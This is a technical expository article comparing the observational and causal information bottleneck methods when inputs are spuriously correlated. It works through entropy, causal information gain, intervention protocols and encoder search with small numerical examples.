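# Causal and observational information bottlenecks when inputs are spuriously correlated

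## What the observational information bottleneck measures

The information bottleneck compresses an input X, such as a sound recording, into a shorter representation T that keeps the information X contains about a target Y, such as the words in the recording. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) introduced it with the example of speech. A transcript takes orders of magnitude fewer bits than the sound wave, so someone who cares only about the words can discard most of the wave. Identifying the speaker requires keeping different parts of it, so the choice of Y determines what information is relevant.

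The standard, observational version measures relevance by statistical association in the data as collected. Photographs of cows mostly show grass and photographs of camels mostly show sand, so the background colour predicts the animal without influencing which animal is there. A feature is spurious if it correlates with the target in this way but does not influence it. A more recent causal version measures relevance by how the target Y changes when someone intervenes to set the representation T. When inputs carry spurious correlations, the two versions can produce different representations from the same data. Whether that is a fault in the observational version depends on what the representation is for.

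### Bits and the objective

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, which people abbreviate as H(0.1). The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after one sees X. Mutual information is the reduction:

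I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The mutual information I(X;Y) is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. It is also symmetric, I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), so its value doesn't show whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or something else causes both.

The bottleneck consists of an encoder q(t|x), a rule that gives the probability of each representation value t for each input x. T depends on X and on nothing else, apart from independent noise. It follows that T cannot hold more information about Y than X does, a fact that information theorists call the data processing inequality. For the same reason I(Y;T) can never exceed I(X;T). Among all encoders, Tishby and colleagues look for the one that minimises

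I(X;T) − β I(Y;T).

I(X;T) is the compression term, the number of bits that T keeps about the input. If it equals 3, T sorts typical inputs into about 2³ = 8 distinguishable groups. I(Y;T) is the observational relevance, and β sets the relative weight of the two terms.

Observational relevance, I(Y;T), is a reasonable objective for prediction. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability to every value of Y, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the value that occurs. Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2026) point out in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* that I(Y;T) is exactly how much observing T lowers the forecaster's lowest achievable average loss.

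At β = 0 only compression counts, and the best T is a constant. A constant remains optimal up to β = 1 because I(Y;T) ≤ I(X;T), so each bit of information about Y requires T to retain at least one bit about X. As β grows without bound, the encoder may keep any detail that increases I(Y;T), and in this full-relevance limit it is restricted only by the number of values available to T. Between these extremes, the solutions trace a trade-off curve of the highest I(Y;T) attainable for each value of I(X;T). The curve rises and flattens, and where it is smooth its slope at the solution for a given β is 1/β.

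*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that the curve consists of two straight pieces when Y is an exact function of X, as in many classification problems. The curve rises by one bit of information about Y for each bit T keeps about X until T holds all of H(Y), and then it is flat. A T that copies Y is optimal for every β above 1, so sweeping β makes the solution jump from a constant T to a full copy of Y. Trivial encoders can reach the points in between, for instance one that outputs Y some of the time and a fixed symbol otherwise. An optimal score therefore does not guarantee an interesting representation, even apart from any question about causes.

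### Finding the encoder

Older theories of lossy compression needed someone to specify in advance how bad it is to replace x by t. Tishby and colleagues derive that penalty from the data. It turns out to be the Kullback–Leibler divergence D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)], which measures the cost, in extra prediction loss, of forecasting Y from t when one could have forecast it from x. The optimal encoder satisfies

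q(t|x) = q(t) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(x,β),

where Z makes the probabilities for each x sum to one and D is in natural-log units. An input is likely to go to a value t that is already common and whose forecast for Y resembles the input's own.

This does not yet give the answer, since q(t) and p(y|t) both depend on the encoder:

q(t) = Σₓ p(x) q(t|x)

p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) q(t|x) p(x) / q(t).

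The three equations must hold simultaneously, and the algorithm cycles through them. It starts from an arbitrary encoder, computes the probability of each t and the distribution of Y given t, updates the encoder using those two quantities, and repeats until the objective stops changing. Kamatsuka and Yoshida prove for a wider family of relevance measures that no step raises the objective. The algorithm can still settle in a local optimum, because the problem is convex in each of the three distributions separately but not jointly. Tishby and colleagues suggest raising β gradually and following the solution, which branches at critical values of β as additional values of T become useful.

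All of this requires tables of probabilities, which nobody has for images. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replace both terms by bounds that a neural network can compute. For relevance they train a second network, a decoder r(y|t) that guesses Y from T. No decoder can beat the true p(y|t) on average, so

I(Y;T) ≥ H(Y) + E[log r(y|t)].

For compression they pick a reference distribution s(t), in their experiments a standard Gaussian, and use

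I(X;T) ≤ E[D[q(t|x) ‖ s(t)]].

H(Y) does not depend on the encoder and drops out. What is left to minimise is the ordinary classification loss plus a penalty:

E[−log r(y|t)] + (1/β) E[D[q(t|x) ‖ s(t)]].

The encoder network outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian, and T is the mean plus random noise scaled by the spread. Because the noise doesn't depend on the network's parameters, gradients pass through T and standard training works. The loss equals the true objective (up to scaling and a constant) only if the decoder matches p(y|t) and the reference distribution matches the actual distribution of T. Otherwise, the loss is higher than the true objective.

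Alemi and colleagues write β in front of the compression term, so a small β in their paper corresponds to a large β in the convention above. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they got a test error of 1.13% with a compression weight of 0.001, compared with 1.38% for the same kind of network without the bottleneck. The error rose sharply once the weight passed about 0.01. At that point T held fewer than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits about the image, too few to tell ten digits apart.

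Removing the penalty leaves ordinary classifier training, which Kolchinsky and colleagues note maximises a lower bound on I(Y;T). The strengths and weaknesses of observational relevance as a score therefore also apply to classifiers trained with the usual loss, since that training pushes up the same quantity, measured on the training data.

### Seeing and setting

We need a causal framework to describe what observational relevance leaves out, and the usual one is Judea Pearl's. A structural causal model lists, for each variable, the variables that directly influence it and a function that computes its value from them and from independent noise. Arrows from causes to effects form a graph without loops. An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the function that normally produces X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged.

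P(Y|x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X happened to equal x, while P(Y|do(x)) is the distribution of Y after someone sets X to x. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) gives about the simplest case where they differ. A variable Z determines both X and Y, with X = Z and Y = Z, and X has no effect on Y. In the data, X and Y match perfectly. If someone sets X, it no longer depends on Z, but Y still does, so P(Y|do(x)) = P(Y) for every x. Z is called a confounder because it influences both the input X and the target Y, which makes them correlated even though neither causes the other.

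Sometimes one can compute P(Y|do(x)) without intervening. If Z is measured, X does not influence it, and it accounts for every non-causal route between X and Y, then the back-door adjustment gives

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z).

Ordinary conditioning uses the same terms with different weights:

P(y|x) = Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z|x).

Seeing x in the data changes which values of z are likely, but setting x does not, so the adjustment weights the values of z by their original proportions. It needs data on every combination of x and z that it averages over. In the example of Tsur and colleagues, X always equals Z, so X = 1 never occurs with Z = 0, and the formula cannot be evaluated without knowledge of the mechanism.

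### Two inputs that agree nine times in ten

The following example shows what the bottleneck measures correctly and what it is not designed to measure. Let C be a fair coin flip. The input has two binary parts, X₁ and X₂. X₁ copies C, X₂ copies C but flips it 10% of the time, and the target Y equals X₁. Both parts are fair, and they agree 90% of the time because C causes both, but only X₁ influences Y.

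Suppose T copies X₂. Uncertainty about Y is 1 bit before T is observed. Y matches T with probability 0.9, so observing T leaves H(0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty, and the observational relevance is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. But P(Y=1|do(X₂=1)) is 0.5, the same as without intervention. Tsur and colleagues describe a measure of the gap between observing a variable and setting it, the average divergence of P(Y|x) from P(Y|do(x)). For X₂ this gap is also 0.531 bits, so all of T's observational relevance reflects the difference between observing X₂ and setting it. For X₁ the gap is zero, since Y is certain to equal 1 whether X₁ = 1 is observed or set.

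It would be wrong to conclude that the observational bottleneck picks X₂. With both inputs available and β = 2, four obvious encoders score as follows (lower is better):

| What T copies | I(X;T), bits | I(Y;T), bits | Objective at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₂ only | 1 | 0.531 | −0.062 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1.469 | 1 | −0.531 |
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Copying X₁ scores best, and by a result of Kolchinsky and colleagues it does so for every β above 1, because Y is an exact function of the input here. The compression term excludes X₂, because keeping it alongside X₁ would add 0.469 bits to that term and no information about Y. In the full-relevance limit this penalty vanishes, so a T with four values may keep both inputs at no loss.

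### When compression removes a spurious input

X₂ dropped out because, given X₁, it is uninformative about Y: p(y|x₁,x₂) = p(y|x₁). Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, prove the general version. If p(y|x) depends on x only through some part of it, F(x), then any encoder can be replaced by one that reads only F(x) and draws T with the old encoder's average probabilities over all inputs sharing that F(x). This preserves the joint distribution of T and F(X), and hence that of T and Y, so relevance stays the same while the compression term does not increase. An optimal encoder can therefore ignore everything outside F(x), whatever β is. The encoder equation above implies the same thing, since x enters it only through p(y|x), so inputs with the same p(y|x) are encoded identically after the first update.

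A sufficient statistic is a function of the data that keeps everything relevant to Y, and a minimal sufficient statistic is the coarsest such function. Most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic that is simpler than the data. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) presents the bottleneck as the relaxation Tishby and colleagues proposed for that reason. The two-input example does have one, X₁.

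An encoder can ignore an input without making T independent of it. When T copies X₁, the encoder no longer uses X₂, but T still shares 0.531 bits with X₂ because the inputs are correlated.

The condition also concerns the distribution that generated the training data, and a sample may not show whether it holds. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) compares the minimal sufficient statistic for a biased training set with the one for an ideal distribution in which every combination of label and spurious attribute is equally common, assuming that p(y|x) is the same in both. If the training data cover all the inputs that the ideal distribution covers, the two statistics coincide, however lopsided the proportions. If some inputs never occur in training, the learned statistic may contain spurious features or miss real ones. In the example,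 only the 10% of cases where X₁ and X₂ disagree distinguish them. If they always agreed, copying X₂ would score exactly as well as copying X₁, and the objective would not favor either. A small sample can have this problem by chance, since 20 draws contain no disagreement about 12% of the time.

Now suppose X₁ is unmeasured and the encoder receives only X₂. Y is then a fair bit that matches the input 90% of the time, a problem Tavakoli and Bose solve. Once β exceeds 1/0.64 ≈ 1.56, the best T changes from a constant to X₂ with some random flips. At β = 2 the best flip rate is about 5%, which leaves roughly 0.41 bits of relevance. As β grows, the flips disappear and relevance climbs to the full 0.531 bits. More compression adds noise to X₂ but cannot replace it with something better, and enough compression removes X₂ and all predictive power.

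A spurious input can also improve prediction when the cause is measured with error. Suppose the encoder sees X₂ and a reading of X₁ that is wrong 20% of the time, with errors independent of everything else. The reading alone gives 0.278 bits about Y, and adding X₂ raises that to 0.636. If the reading is 1 and X₂ is 0, the probability that Y = 1 is only 0.31, so the best forecast is Y = 0, which matches X₂ even though X₂ has no influence on Y. An optimal encoder with a large enough β will therefore keep X₂, which is the right choice if the goal is prediction.

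Randomness in Y does no harm if it is independent of the spurious feature. If Y were X₁ with occasional independent flips, X₂ would still add nothing once X₁ is known. The problem arises when the spurious feature carries information about the randomness. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (2021) analyses a set-up in which causal features produce Y with added noise, and Y then generates spurious features through a relationship that varies between data sources. The spurious features reflect the noise in Y, which the causal features cannot, so they remain informative even when every cause is known exactly. A confounder that affects Y by a route the measured inputs do not capture creates the same problem. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen mainly object, in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024), that under heavy confounding the observational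 objective preserves causally spurious information, and people may then misread the values of T as meaningful interventions.

The last failure occurs when X contains the cause but the encoder cannot extract it. Suppose Y is the product of two independent fair inputs A and B, each +1 or −1. An encoder that can read only one input at a time gets zero bits about Y from either A or B, but 0.531 bits from any spurious X₂ that matches Y 90% of the time, so it selects X₂. Tavakoli and Bose's theorem allows every possible encoder, and they state explicitly that a restricted class may not reach the optimum it describes. Neural networks are a less clear-cut case. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes a setting where the real features fully determine the label and the spurious ones only partly do, as in the two-input example,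 and calls it one of the most canonical. In theory, compression solves this setting, but the correlation is still a challenge for learners in practice. One suggested reason is that features differ in how hard it is to estimate the label from them.

### Spurious for what purpose

So far "spurious" has meant non-causal, as it does in statistics, but a spurious feature can still be worth keeping. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon drives both, and changing the tide would not brighten the sky, yet brightness predicts the tide fairly well and will probably continue to. They also coded 65 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found that very few relied on a causal definition. Researchers mostly judged a correlation by whether it was relevant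 to the task, carried over to new data, resembled what a human would use, or did harm.

The chest X-ray example shows how the conclusion can change with the purpose. A network trained to detect pneumonia at three American hospitals had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token's position differed slightly between hospitals, and so did the prevalence of pneumonia.

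For prediction in the same population, the token is useful evidence, and the observational score is right to count it. I(Y;T) is by definition how much T improves forecasts of Y on data from that source. In the two-input example, a forecaster who sees only X₂ is right 90% of the time and has an average log loss of 0.469 bits per case instead of 1. A causal score would give X₂ no value, and a forecaster who dropped X₂ for that reason would predict worse.

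I(Y;T) describes only the data it was computed from, so it does not show whether T will predict Y equally well in a new population. At a fourth hospital, the technicians may put the token somewhere else. If X₁ and X₂ agree only half the time in the new data, a forecaster who keeps announcing 90% incurs a log loss of 1.74 bits per case, which is worse than ignoring X₂. Transfer requires the relation between T and Y to stay the same. Causation is one reason it might, but not the only one. Moonlight, for example, would predict the tides just as well next year, even though it doesn't cause them.

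Someone who wants to control Y needs a score based on P(Y|do(t)) rather than P(Y|t), such as the causal information gain that Simoes and colleagues use in place of I(Y;T). A stable correlation with Y is not enough. Moving the token does not cure anyone, and setting X₂ to any value leaves Y unchanged, however reliably the two agree.

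## How interventional relevance changes the objective

The causal information bottleneck, which Simoes and colleagues presented at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, keeps the compression term and replaces the relevance term. Among all encoders it looks for the one that minimises

I(X;T) − β I_c(Y|do(T)).

The causal information gain, I_c(Y|do(T)), measures how much setting T reduces uncertainty about Y. Only this relevance term involves an intervention; the compression term still refers to inputs as they occur in the data. Defining the intervention takes some work because T is a constructed summary of X that nobody can set directly.

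### Causal entropy and causal information gain

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, define the gain for an ordinary variable X. Someone draws a value x from a distribution π(x), independently of everything else in the system, and sets X to it. The distribution π is the intervention protocol. Causal entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average:

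H_c(Y|do(X)) = Σₓ π(x) H(Y|do(x)),

where H(Y|do(x)) is the entropy of P(Y|do(x)). The causal information gain compares this with the entropy Y had before anyone intervened:

I_c(Y|do(X)) = H(Y) − H_c(Y|do(X)).

Philosophers of science had earlier proposed the same quantity for the special case in which every setting is equally likely.

The 2023 paper illustrates causal information gain with an ice-cream shop whose daily sales are low, medium or high. Warm weather and advertising both raise sales, and warm weather also makes people wear shorts. Sales have an entropy of 1.41 bits. Observing how many people wear shorts removes 0.56 bits, and observing whether the shop advertises removes 0.41, so mutual information ranks shorts above advertising. The causal information gain is 0.41 bits for advertising and zero for shorts.

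The gain I_c(Y|do(X)) is zero whenever X has no effect on Y, since P(Y|do(x)) then equals P(Y) for every x. This makes the gain asymmetric. In a causal graph without loops, X and Y cannot each affect the other, so at least one of I_c(Y|do(X)) and I_c(X|do(Y)) is zero.

The converse fails because an intervention can change the distribution of Y without changing its entropy. Simoes and colleagues construct a system in which, for one choice of the noise parameter, Y equals 1 with probability 0.9 both without intervention and when X is set to 0, but with probability 0.1 when X is set to 1. The entropy of Y is 0.469 bits in all three cases, so the gain is zero under every protocol, even though setting X to 1 has a large effect. The gain measures how much more predictable Y becomes, which is only part of what people usually mean by control.

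### Why the gain can be negative

Observing one variable never increases the average uncertainty about another, but intervening on it can. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) shows this with a switch X that is on 10% of the time. When the switch is off, Y is always 0, and when it is on, Y is a fair coin flip. Without intervention, Y is 1 in 5% of cases and has an entropy of 0.286 bits. If an intervention turns the switch on half the time, the average entropy of Y given the switch setting is 0.5 bits, so the causal information gain is −0.214 bits. The intervention makes Y harder to predict because the switch is on more often, which is when Y is random.

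For the same system, a protocol that turns the switch on 10% of the time would give a gain of 0.186 bits, and one that always turns it off would give 0.286 bits. So a value of I_c means little unless you know the protocol.

The negative value arises because H(Y) describes the undisturbed system while H_c describes an experiment. The 2024 paper proves that causal entropy is an ordinary conditional entropy within that experiment, in which X follows π and the experimenter knows which value X received. Writing I_π and H_π for quantities computed in the experiment, it follows that

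I_c(Y|do(X)) = I_π(X;Y) + [H(Y) − H_π(Y)].

The mutual information I_π cannot be negative. The bracketed term is the change in the overall entropy of Y caused by running the experiment at all, and it can have either sign. For the switch, I_π is 0.311 bits and the bracketed term is −0.525 bits.

The data processing inequality also fails for the gain. Simoes and colleagues give a chain X → Y → Z in which one setting of X leaves two of Y's three values possible, and Z records only whether Y took the third. Under a protocol that always uses this setting, the gain is 0.5 bits for Y and 1 bit for Z, although Z is further from the intervention.

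### Setting a representation

Someone who wants to set T to the value t has to set X to something. The encoder gives the probability of t for each input, and Bayes' rule turns this around:

π(x|t) = q(t|x) π(x) / Σ_x′ q(t|x′) π(x′).

Simoes and colleagues call this the intervention decoder. To set T to t, one draws an input x from π(x|t) and sets X to it. The effect is the average over the draws:

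P(y|do(t)) = Σₓ π(x|t) P(y|do(x)).

The protocol for T follows from the one for X, since T takes the value t with probability π(t) = Σₓ q(t|x) π(x). In practice, π is set to be uniform, so every possible input has the same weight.

In the earlier example with two binary inputs, only X₁ influences Y, and X₂ agrees with X₁ nine times in ten. A uniform protocol gives each of the four input pairs a probability of one quarter. If T copies X₂, setting T to 1 sets X to (0,1) or (1,1) with equal probability, so Y is 1 half the time and the gain is zero. If T copies X₁, the gain is 1 bit. At β = 2, the objective for copying X₁ stays at −1, while the objective for copying X₂ worsens from −0.062 to 1.

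This depends on the protocol. If π were the observed distribution p(x), setting the T that copies X₂ to 1 would set X to (1,1) nine times in ten. Y would then be 1 with probability 0.9, and T would regain all of its 0.531 bits. Setting T sets both inputs, so if the protocol correlates them, setting a representation that depends only on X₂ still changes X₁. The uniform protocol prevents this by making the two inputs independent. However, it gives half its weight to pairs that disagree, which make up only 10% of the data and whose effects are therefore the hardest to estimate from a sample.

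The same difficulty arises in causal abstraction, which relates detailed causal models to coarser ones. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) give an example with two cheap insurance plans, one of which pays 90% of claims and the other 10%. An analyst who groups both plans as "cheap" can no longer determine the effect of giving someone a cheap plan. The average share of claims paid is 50% if the plans are weighted equally, but 74% if the insurer offers the better plan four times as often as the worse one. Xia and Bareinboim address this by treating an intervention on the coarse variable as a distribution over interventions on the detailed one, as the intervention decoder does.

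*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires the modeller to state how people will carry out the coarse intervention, for instance that doctors will change total cholesterol only through a certain set of diets. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) adds that fixing a total does not determine whether its components are still affected by their usual causes. In the causal bottleneck they are not, because every draw from the decoder is a full intervention do(x).

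Simoes and colleagues reply that their T is a construct, so they may define how setting it works as long as they apply the definition consistently. They contrast it with temperature, a pre-existing quantity whose effect on the particles in a room may depend on the type of radiator. This is a fair answer to the charge of ambiguity, but it doesn't show that the resulting number corresponds to an intervention anybody would make. For example, a geneticist who can edit only some combinations of genes would want a protocol restricted to those combinations.

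### What the causal score amounts to

Averaging the decoder over the values of T gives back the original protocol, Σ_t π(t) π(x|t) = π(x). The overall distribution of Y in the experiment is therefore Σₓ π(x) P(y|do(x)), whichever encoder one uses. This makes the bracket in the decomposition above, with T in place of X, the same constant for all encoders. The causal bottleneck ranks encoders exactly as

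I(X;T) − β I_π(T;Y)

would. Interventional relevance is the familiar mutual information, computed in a hypothetical randomised experiment rather than in the data as collected.

It follows that T can never have a larger gain than X under the same protocol, even though the data processing inequality fails for gains in general. It also follows that the baseline for T's gain should be the gain of a constant T, not zero. In the switch example with a uniform protocol, a T that copies the switch has a gain of −0.214 bits and a constant T has a gain of −0.525 bits, so copying the switch provides 0.311 bits of control.

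Other protocols lack this property. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) gives equal probability to each value of the coarse variable T, and then to each input within that value. If T has two values, one covering three inputs and the other covering one, this protocol sets each value half the time, while the protocol of Simoes and colleagues sets the first value three quarters of the time. Under equal weighting, the overall distribution of Y changes with the encoder, so one can no longer drop the bracket when comparing encoders.

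### Two conditions for an optimal representation

Simoes and colleagues define an optimal representation T as one that has a chosen amount D of interventional relevance, I_c(Y|do(T)) = D, and the smallest I(X;T) of any representation with that amount. The objective at the start of this section combines these conditions into a single minimisation, with β as the weight on relevance. One chooses β and learns the resulting D only after minimising. As with the ordinary bottleneck, several values of β can lead to the same D.

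For computation they rescale the objective to

(1 − γ) I(X;T) − γ I_c(Y|do(T)), with γ = β/(1 + β).

At γ = 0 only compression counts, and at γ = 1 only relevance does. The latter is the full-relevance limit.

### The optimum in the full-relevance limit

In that limit, the solution has a simple description that predates the causal bottleneck. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) put two inputs in the same causal class if setting X to either one gives the same distribution of Y, and in the same observational class if observing either one does.

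Their running example is an image that may contain a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, both or neither. A hidden fair coin determines whether there is a vertical bar and also influences Y directly. Another hidden coin determines whether there is a horizontal bar, and the horizontal bar itself influences Y. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose the four kinds of image are the only input values, and Y = 1 occurs with these probabilities:

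| Image contains | P(Y=1) when seen | P(Y=1) when set |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Both bars | 0.9 | 0.65 |

Drawing a vertical bar does not change the coin, so when we set the image, we average the probabilities over both of the coin's outcomes. For an image with a horizontal bar, the average is (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65. The four observational classes therefore reduce to two causal classes, images with a horizontal bar and images without one.

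If T can take two values and we ignore compression, the observational bottleneck does best by grouping 0.1 with 0.4 and 0.6 with 0.9. T then encodes the vertical bar, which has an observational relevance of 0.189 bits, compared with 0.066 bits for the horizontal bar. The interventional relevance of the vertical bar is zero, while that of the horizontal bar is still 0.066 bits. The causal bottleneck therefore encodes the horizontal bar, and the two representations share no information.

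Simoes and colleagues prove this in general. If X has n causal classes and T has exactly n values, the encoders that maximise interventional relevance are those that send each causal class to its own value of T. The proof requires only that π gives every input positive probability.

1. H(Y) does not depend on the encoder, so maximising the gain means minimising the causal entropy Σ_t π(t) H(Y|do(t)).

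2. Setting T to t mixes the distributions P(Y|do(x)) with weights π(x|t). The entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its components, and the two are equal only if all components with positive weight are identical. So H(Y|do(t)) ≥ Σₓ π(x|t) H(Y|do(x)).

3. Multiplying by π(t) and summing over t gives H_c(Y|do(T)) ≥ Σₓ π(x) H(Y|do(x)). The right-hand side does not involve the encoder, so it is a floor for all of them.

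4. An encoder that gives each causal class its own value mixes only identical distributions, so it reaches the floor.

5. Any other encoder that reaches the floor must also avoid mixing classes. Each of the n classes then needs at least one value to itself, and there are only n values, so each class gets exactly one. All inputs in a class go to that value with certainty.

The proof printed in the paper's appendix states the inequality of step 2 the wrong way round, but its conclusion is correct.

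When T has exactly n values and compression has no weight, every protocol that covers all inputs gives the same solution, the causal classes, so the result does not depend on the arbitrary choice that seemed worrying above. With more than n values, the causal classes remain optimal but are no longer the only solution, since T can split a class without worsening the objective. With fewer than n values, T must merge some classes, and the protocol affects which ones. The protocol also matters as soon as compression has any weight.

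In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015), setting the coarse variable to a class means setting X to any member of that class. The paper deliberately specifies no protocol, that is, no distribution over interventions, and it needs none because all members of a class have the same effect. The bottleneck must also score encoders that mix classes, and these do need a protocol.

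Replacing P(Y|do(x)) with P(Y|x) in the five steps shows that the ordinary bottleneck recovers the observational classes when T has one value for each of them. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, for almost all distributions of the kind they consider, inputs in the same observational class also share a causal class, so the observational classes subdivide the causal ones. The exceptions are coincidences, as when each kind of single-bar image gives Y = 1 with probability 0.5. These images would then form one observational class, although only one kind contains the bar that matters. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the result to continuous variables by sorting values into bins.

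Because of nesting, an experimenter can try one image from each observational class rather than every image. But when T has few values, the observational bottleneck can still merge observational classes from different causal classes, as the two-valued T did in the example above.

In practice, one must know n in advance or try several values. Estimated effects are also never exactly equal, so in a finite sample nearly every input would form its own class. The algorithm in Chalupka and colleagues therefore clusters the estimated effects and then merges clusters whose effects are similar. Someone who already has a reliable table of P(Y|do(x)) could find the full-relevance optimum without a bottleneck by grouping equal rows. When T must be smaller, the bottleneck provides a principled way to merge rows that differ.

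### Computing the effects from observed data

Everything so far takes P(y|do(x)) as given. If a measured variable Z satisfies the conditions for back-door adjustment between X and Y, one can substitute that formula into the definition of setting T:

P(y|do(t)) = Σₓ π(x|t) P(y|do(x))

= Σₓ π(x|t) Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z)

= Σ_z P(z) Σₓ P(y|x,z) q(t|x) π(x) / Σ_x′ q(t|x′) π(x′).

This is the back-door adjustment for T. It differs from the adjustment for X only in that, within each group Z = z, it averages over the inputs that t stands for. Ordinary conditioning would give

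P(y|t) = Σₓ p(x|t) Σ_z P(y|x,z) P(z|x).

The weights on z differ, and so do the weights on x, which now reflect the protocol π. The two formulas can therefore disagree even without a confounder if π differs from p. The table of P(y|do(x)) does not depend on the encoder, so one can compute it once before the search begins.

The method needs a suitable Z but not the full causal graph, and no one can confirm from the data alone that a candidate is suitable. In the bar images, a vertical bar appears exactly when the hidden coin comes up heads, so even if someone records the coin, the images also lack some of the combinations of x and z that the adjustment averages over.

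A larger sample would not solve this problem, because a rival causal model predicts the same joint distribution of coin, image and Y. In the rival, the coin has no direct influence on Y, and the vertical bar itself raises the probability that Y = 1. Drawing a vertical bar raises that probability by 0.5 in the rival but has no effect on Y in the original model. The rival therefore has four causal classes, while the original has two. No optimiser can choose between the models from the distribution they share. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) describes identifiability as failing when two causal models both fit the structural assumptions and the observed distribution but imply different effects.

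*Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) studies an alternative to back-door adjustment for identifying an effect. In its basic form, this alternative uses a measured variable that carries the whole effect of X on Y. It is useful when an experiment would be unethical, as with inducing stress in pregnant women to see how it affects the fetus. When an experiment is possible, the measured effects can be used directly. Simoes and colleagues need only P(y|do(x)) for the inputs, and the step from there to T is the same however it is obtained.

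### Searching for the encoder

The ordinary bottleneck has an algorithm that alternates between three equations. Simoes and colleagues give two reasons for not adapting it to the causal objective. First, setting the derivative of the causal objective to zero gives a much more complicated expression. Second, the original derivation writes mutual information as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, but the causal information gain can be negative. They add that they have not shown that an alternating algorithm is impossible.

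The obstacle is in fact smaller than these reasons suggest. For a fixed protocol the gain differs from a mutual information only by a constant, and constants do not affect the minimum. What remains is that compression weights inputs by p(x) and relevance weights them by π(x). Carrying both weights through the derivation gives, for every input with p(x) > 0,

q(t|x) = q(t) exp(−β [π(x)/p(x)] D[P(y|do(x)) ‖ P(y|do(t))]) / Z(x,β),

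where Z(x,β) is again the normalising constant and D is in natural-log units. This is the ordinary encoder equation with effects in place of forecasts and a separate β for each input. An input that is rare in the data but common in the protocol gets a larger β, because keeping its details costs little compression. To see that alternation works, replace q(t) and P(y|do(t)) in the objective by arbitrary distributions s(t) and r(y|t). The objective is lowest when these equal the true ones, so updating s, r and the encoder in turn never raises it. Like the original algorithm, this one can stop at a local optimum.

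Simoes and colleagues instead use projected gradient descent. They store the encoder as a table in which each row gives the probabilities of the values of T for one input. Each iteration changes the table by a small step in the direction that lowers the objective fastest. After the step, a row may no longer be a probability distribution, so the algorithm replaces it with the nearest probability distribution. For example, if a step turns the row (0.7, 0.3) into (1.1, 0.1), the projection returns (1, 0).

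Gradient descent stops at the first local minimum it reaches, so simulated annealing is added for the harder problems. At each iteration, the algorithm proposes a random encoder at a distance equal to the step size. It accepts the proposal if the objective is lower. If the objective is higher by Δ, it accepts with probability exp(−Δ/τ), where τ is a temperature, and otherwise takes an ordinary gradient step. The temperature shrinks by 1% per iteration, so the algorithm becomes less likely to accept a given increase in the objective. Several searches are run with different settings because a single search can still get stuck.

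Many of the local optima they found were encoders that left some values of T unused. Penalizing these encoders made the search find the right answer much more often in the full-relevance limit. The penalty is sensible when the number of values T should have is known, as in a simulation. If T had too many values, the penalty would push the search to split causal classes unnecessarily.

The first check used a system without confounders in which Y depends noisily on whether X is odd or even. Projected gradient descent recovered parity in every full-relevance run, and so did the ordinary bottleneck, as expected when observing X and setting X give the same distribution of Y. The next two sections cover confounded systems, where the two methods give different results.

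All of this assumes discrete variables and a table small enough to store. Four binary inputs have 16 combinations, but thirty have more than a billion. The back-door formula needs data for each combination in every group z. Simoes and colleagues leave continuous variables to future work and suggest neural approximations like those used for the ordinary bottleneck. They also expect larger problems to need better ways of escaping local optima.

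### When the target causes the input

Suppose X is an image of a handwritten digit and Y is the digit the writer meant to write. The writer's intention causes the image, so altering the pixels afterwards does not change Y. This means P(y|do(x)) = P(y) for every image, and averaging over images gives P(y|do(t)) = P(y) for every value t of every representation. The causal entropy therefore equals H(Y), and interventional relevance is zero for every encoder and protocol.

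When the label is the digit the writer intended, editing a scan cannot change it, so the causal objective reduces to I(X;T). For every finite β, the minimum is a constant T, which discards the image, and in the full-relevance limit all encoders tie. This score correctly reflects that the image has no causal effect on the label, but it is no use for building a classifier, even though the image may identify the digit almost perfectly. Chalupka and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the target comes after the image in time and that the image does not represent the target.

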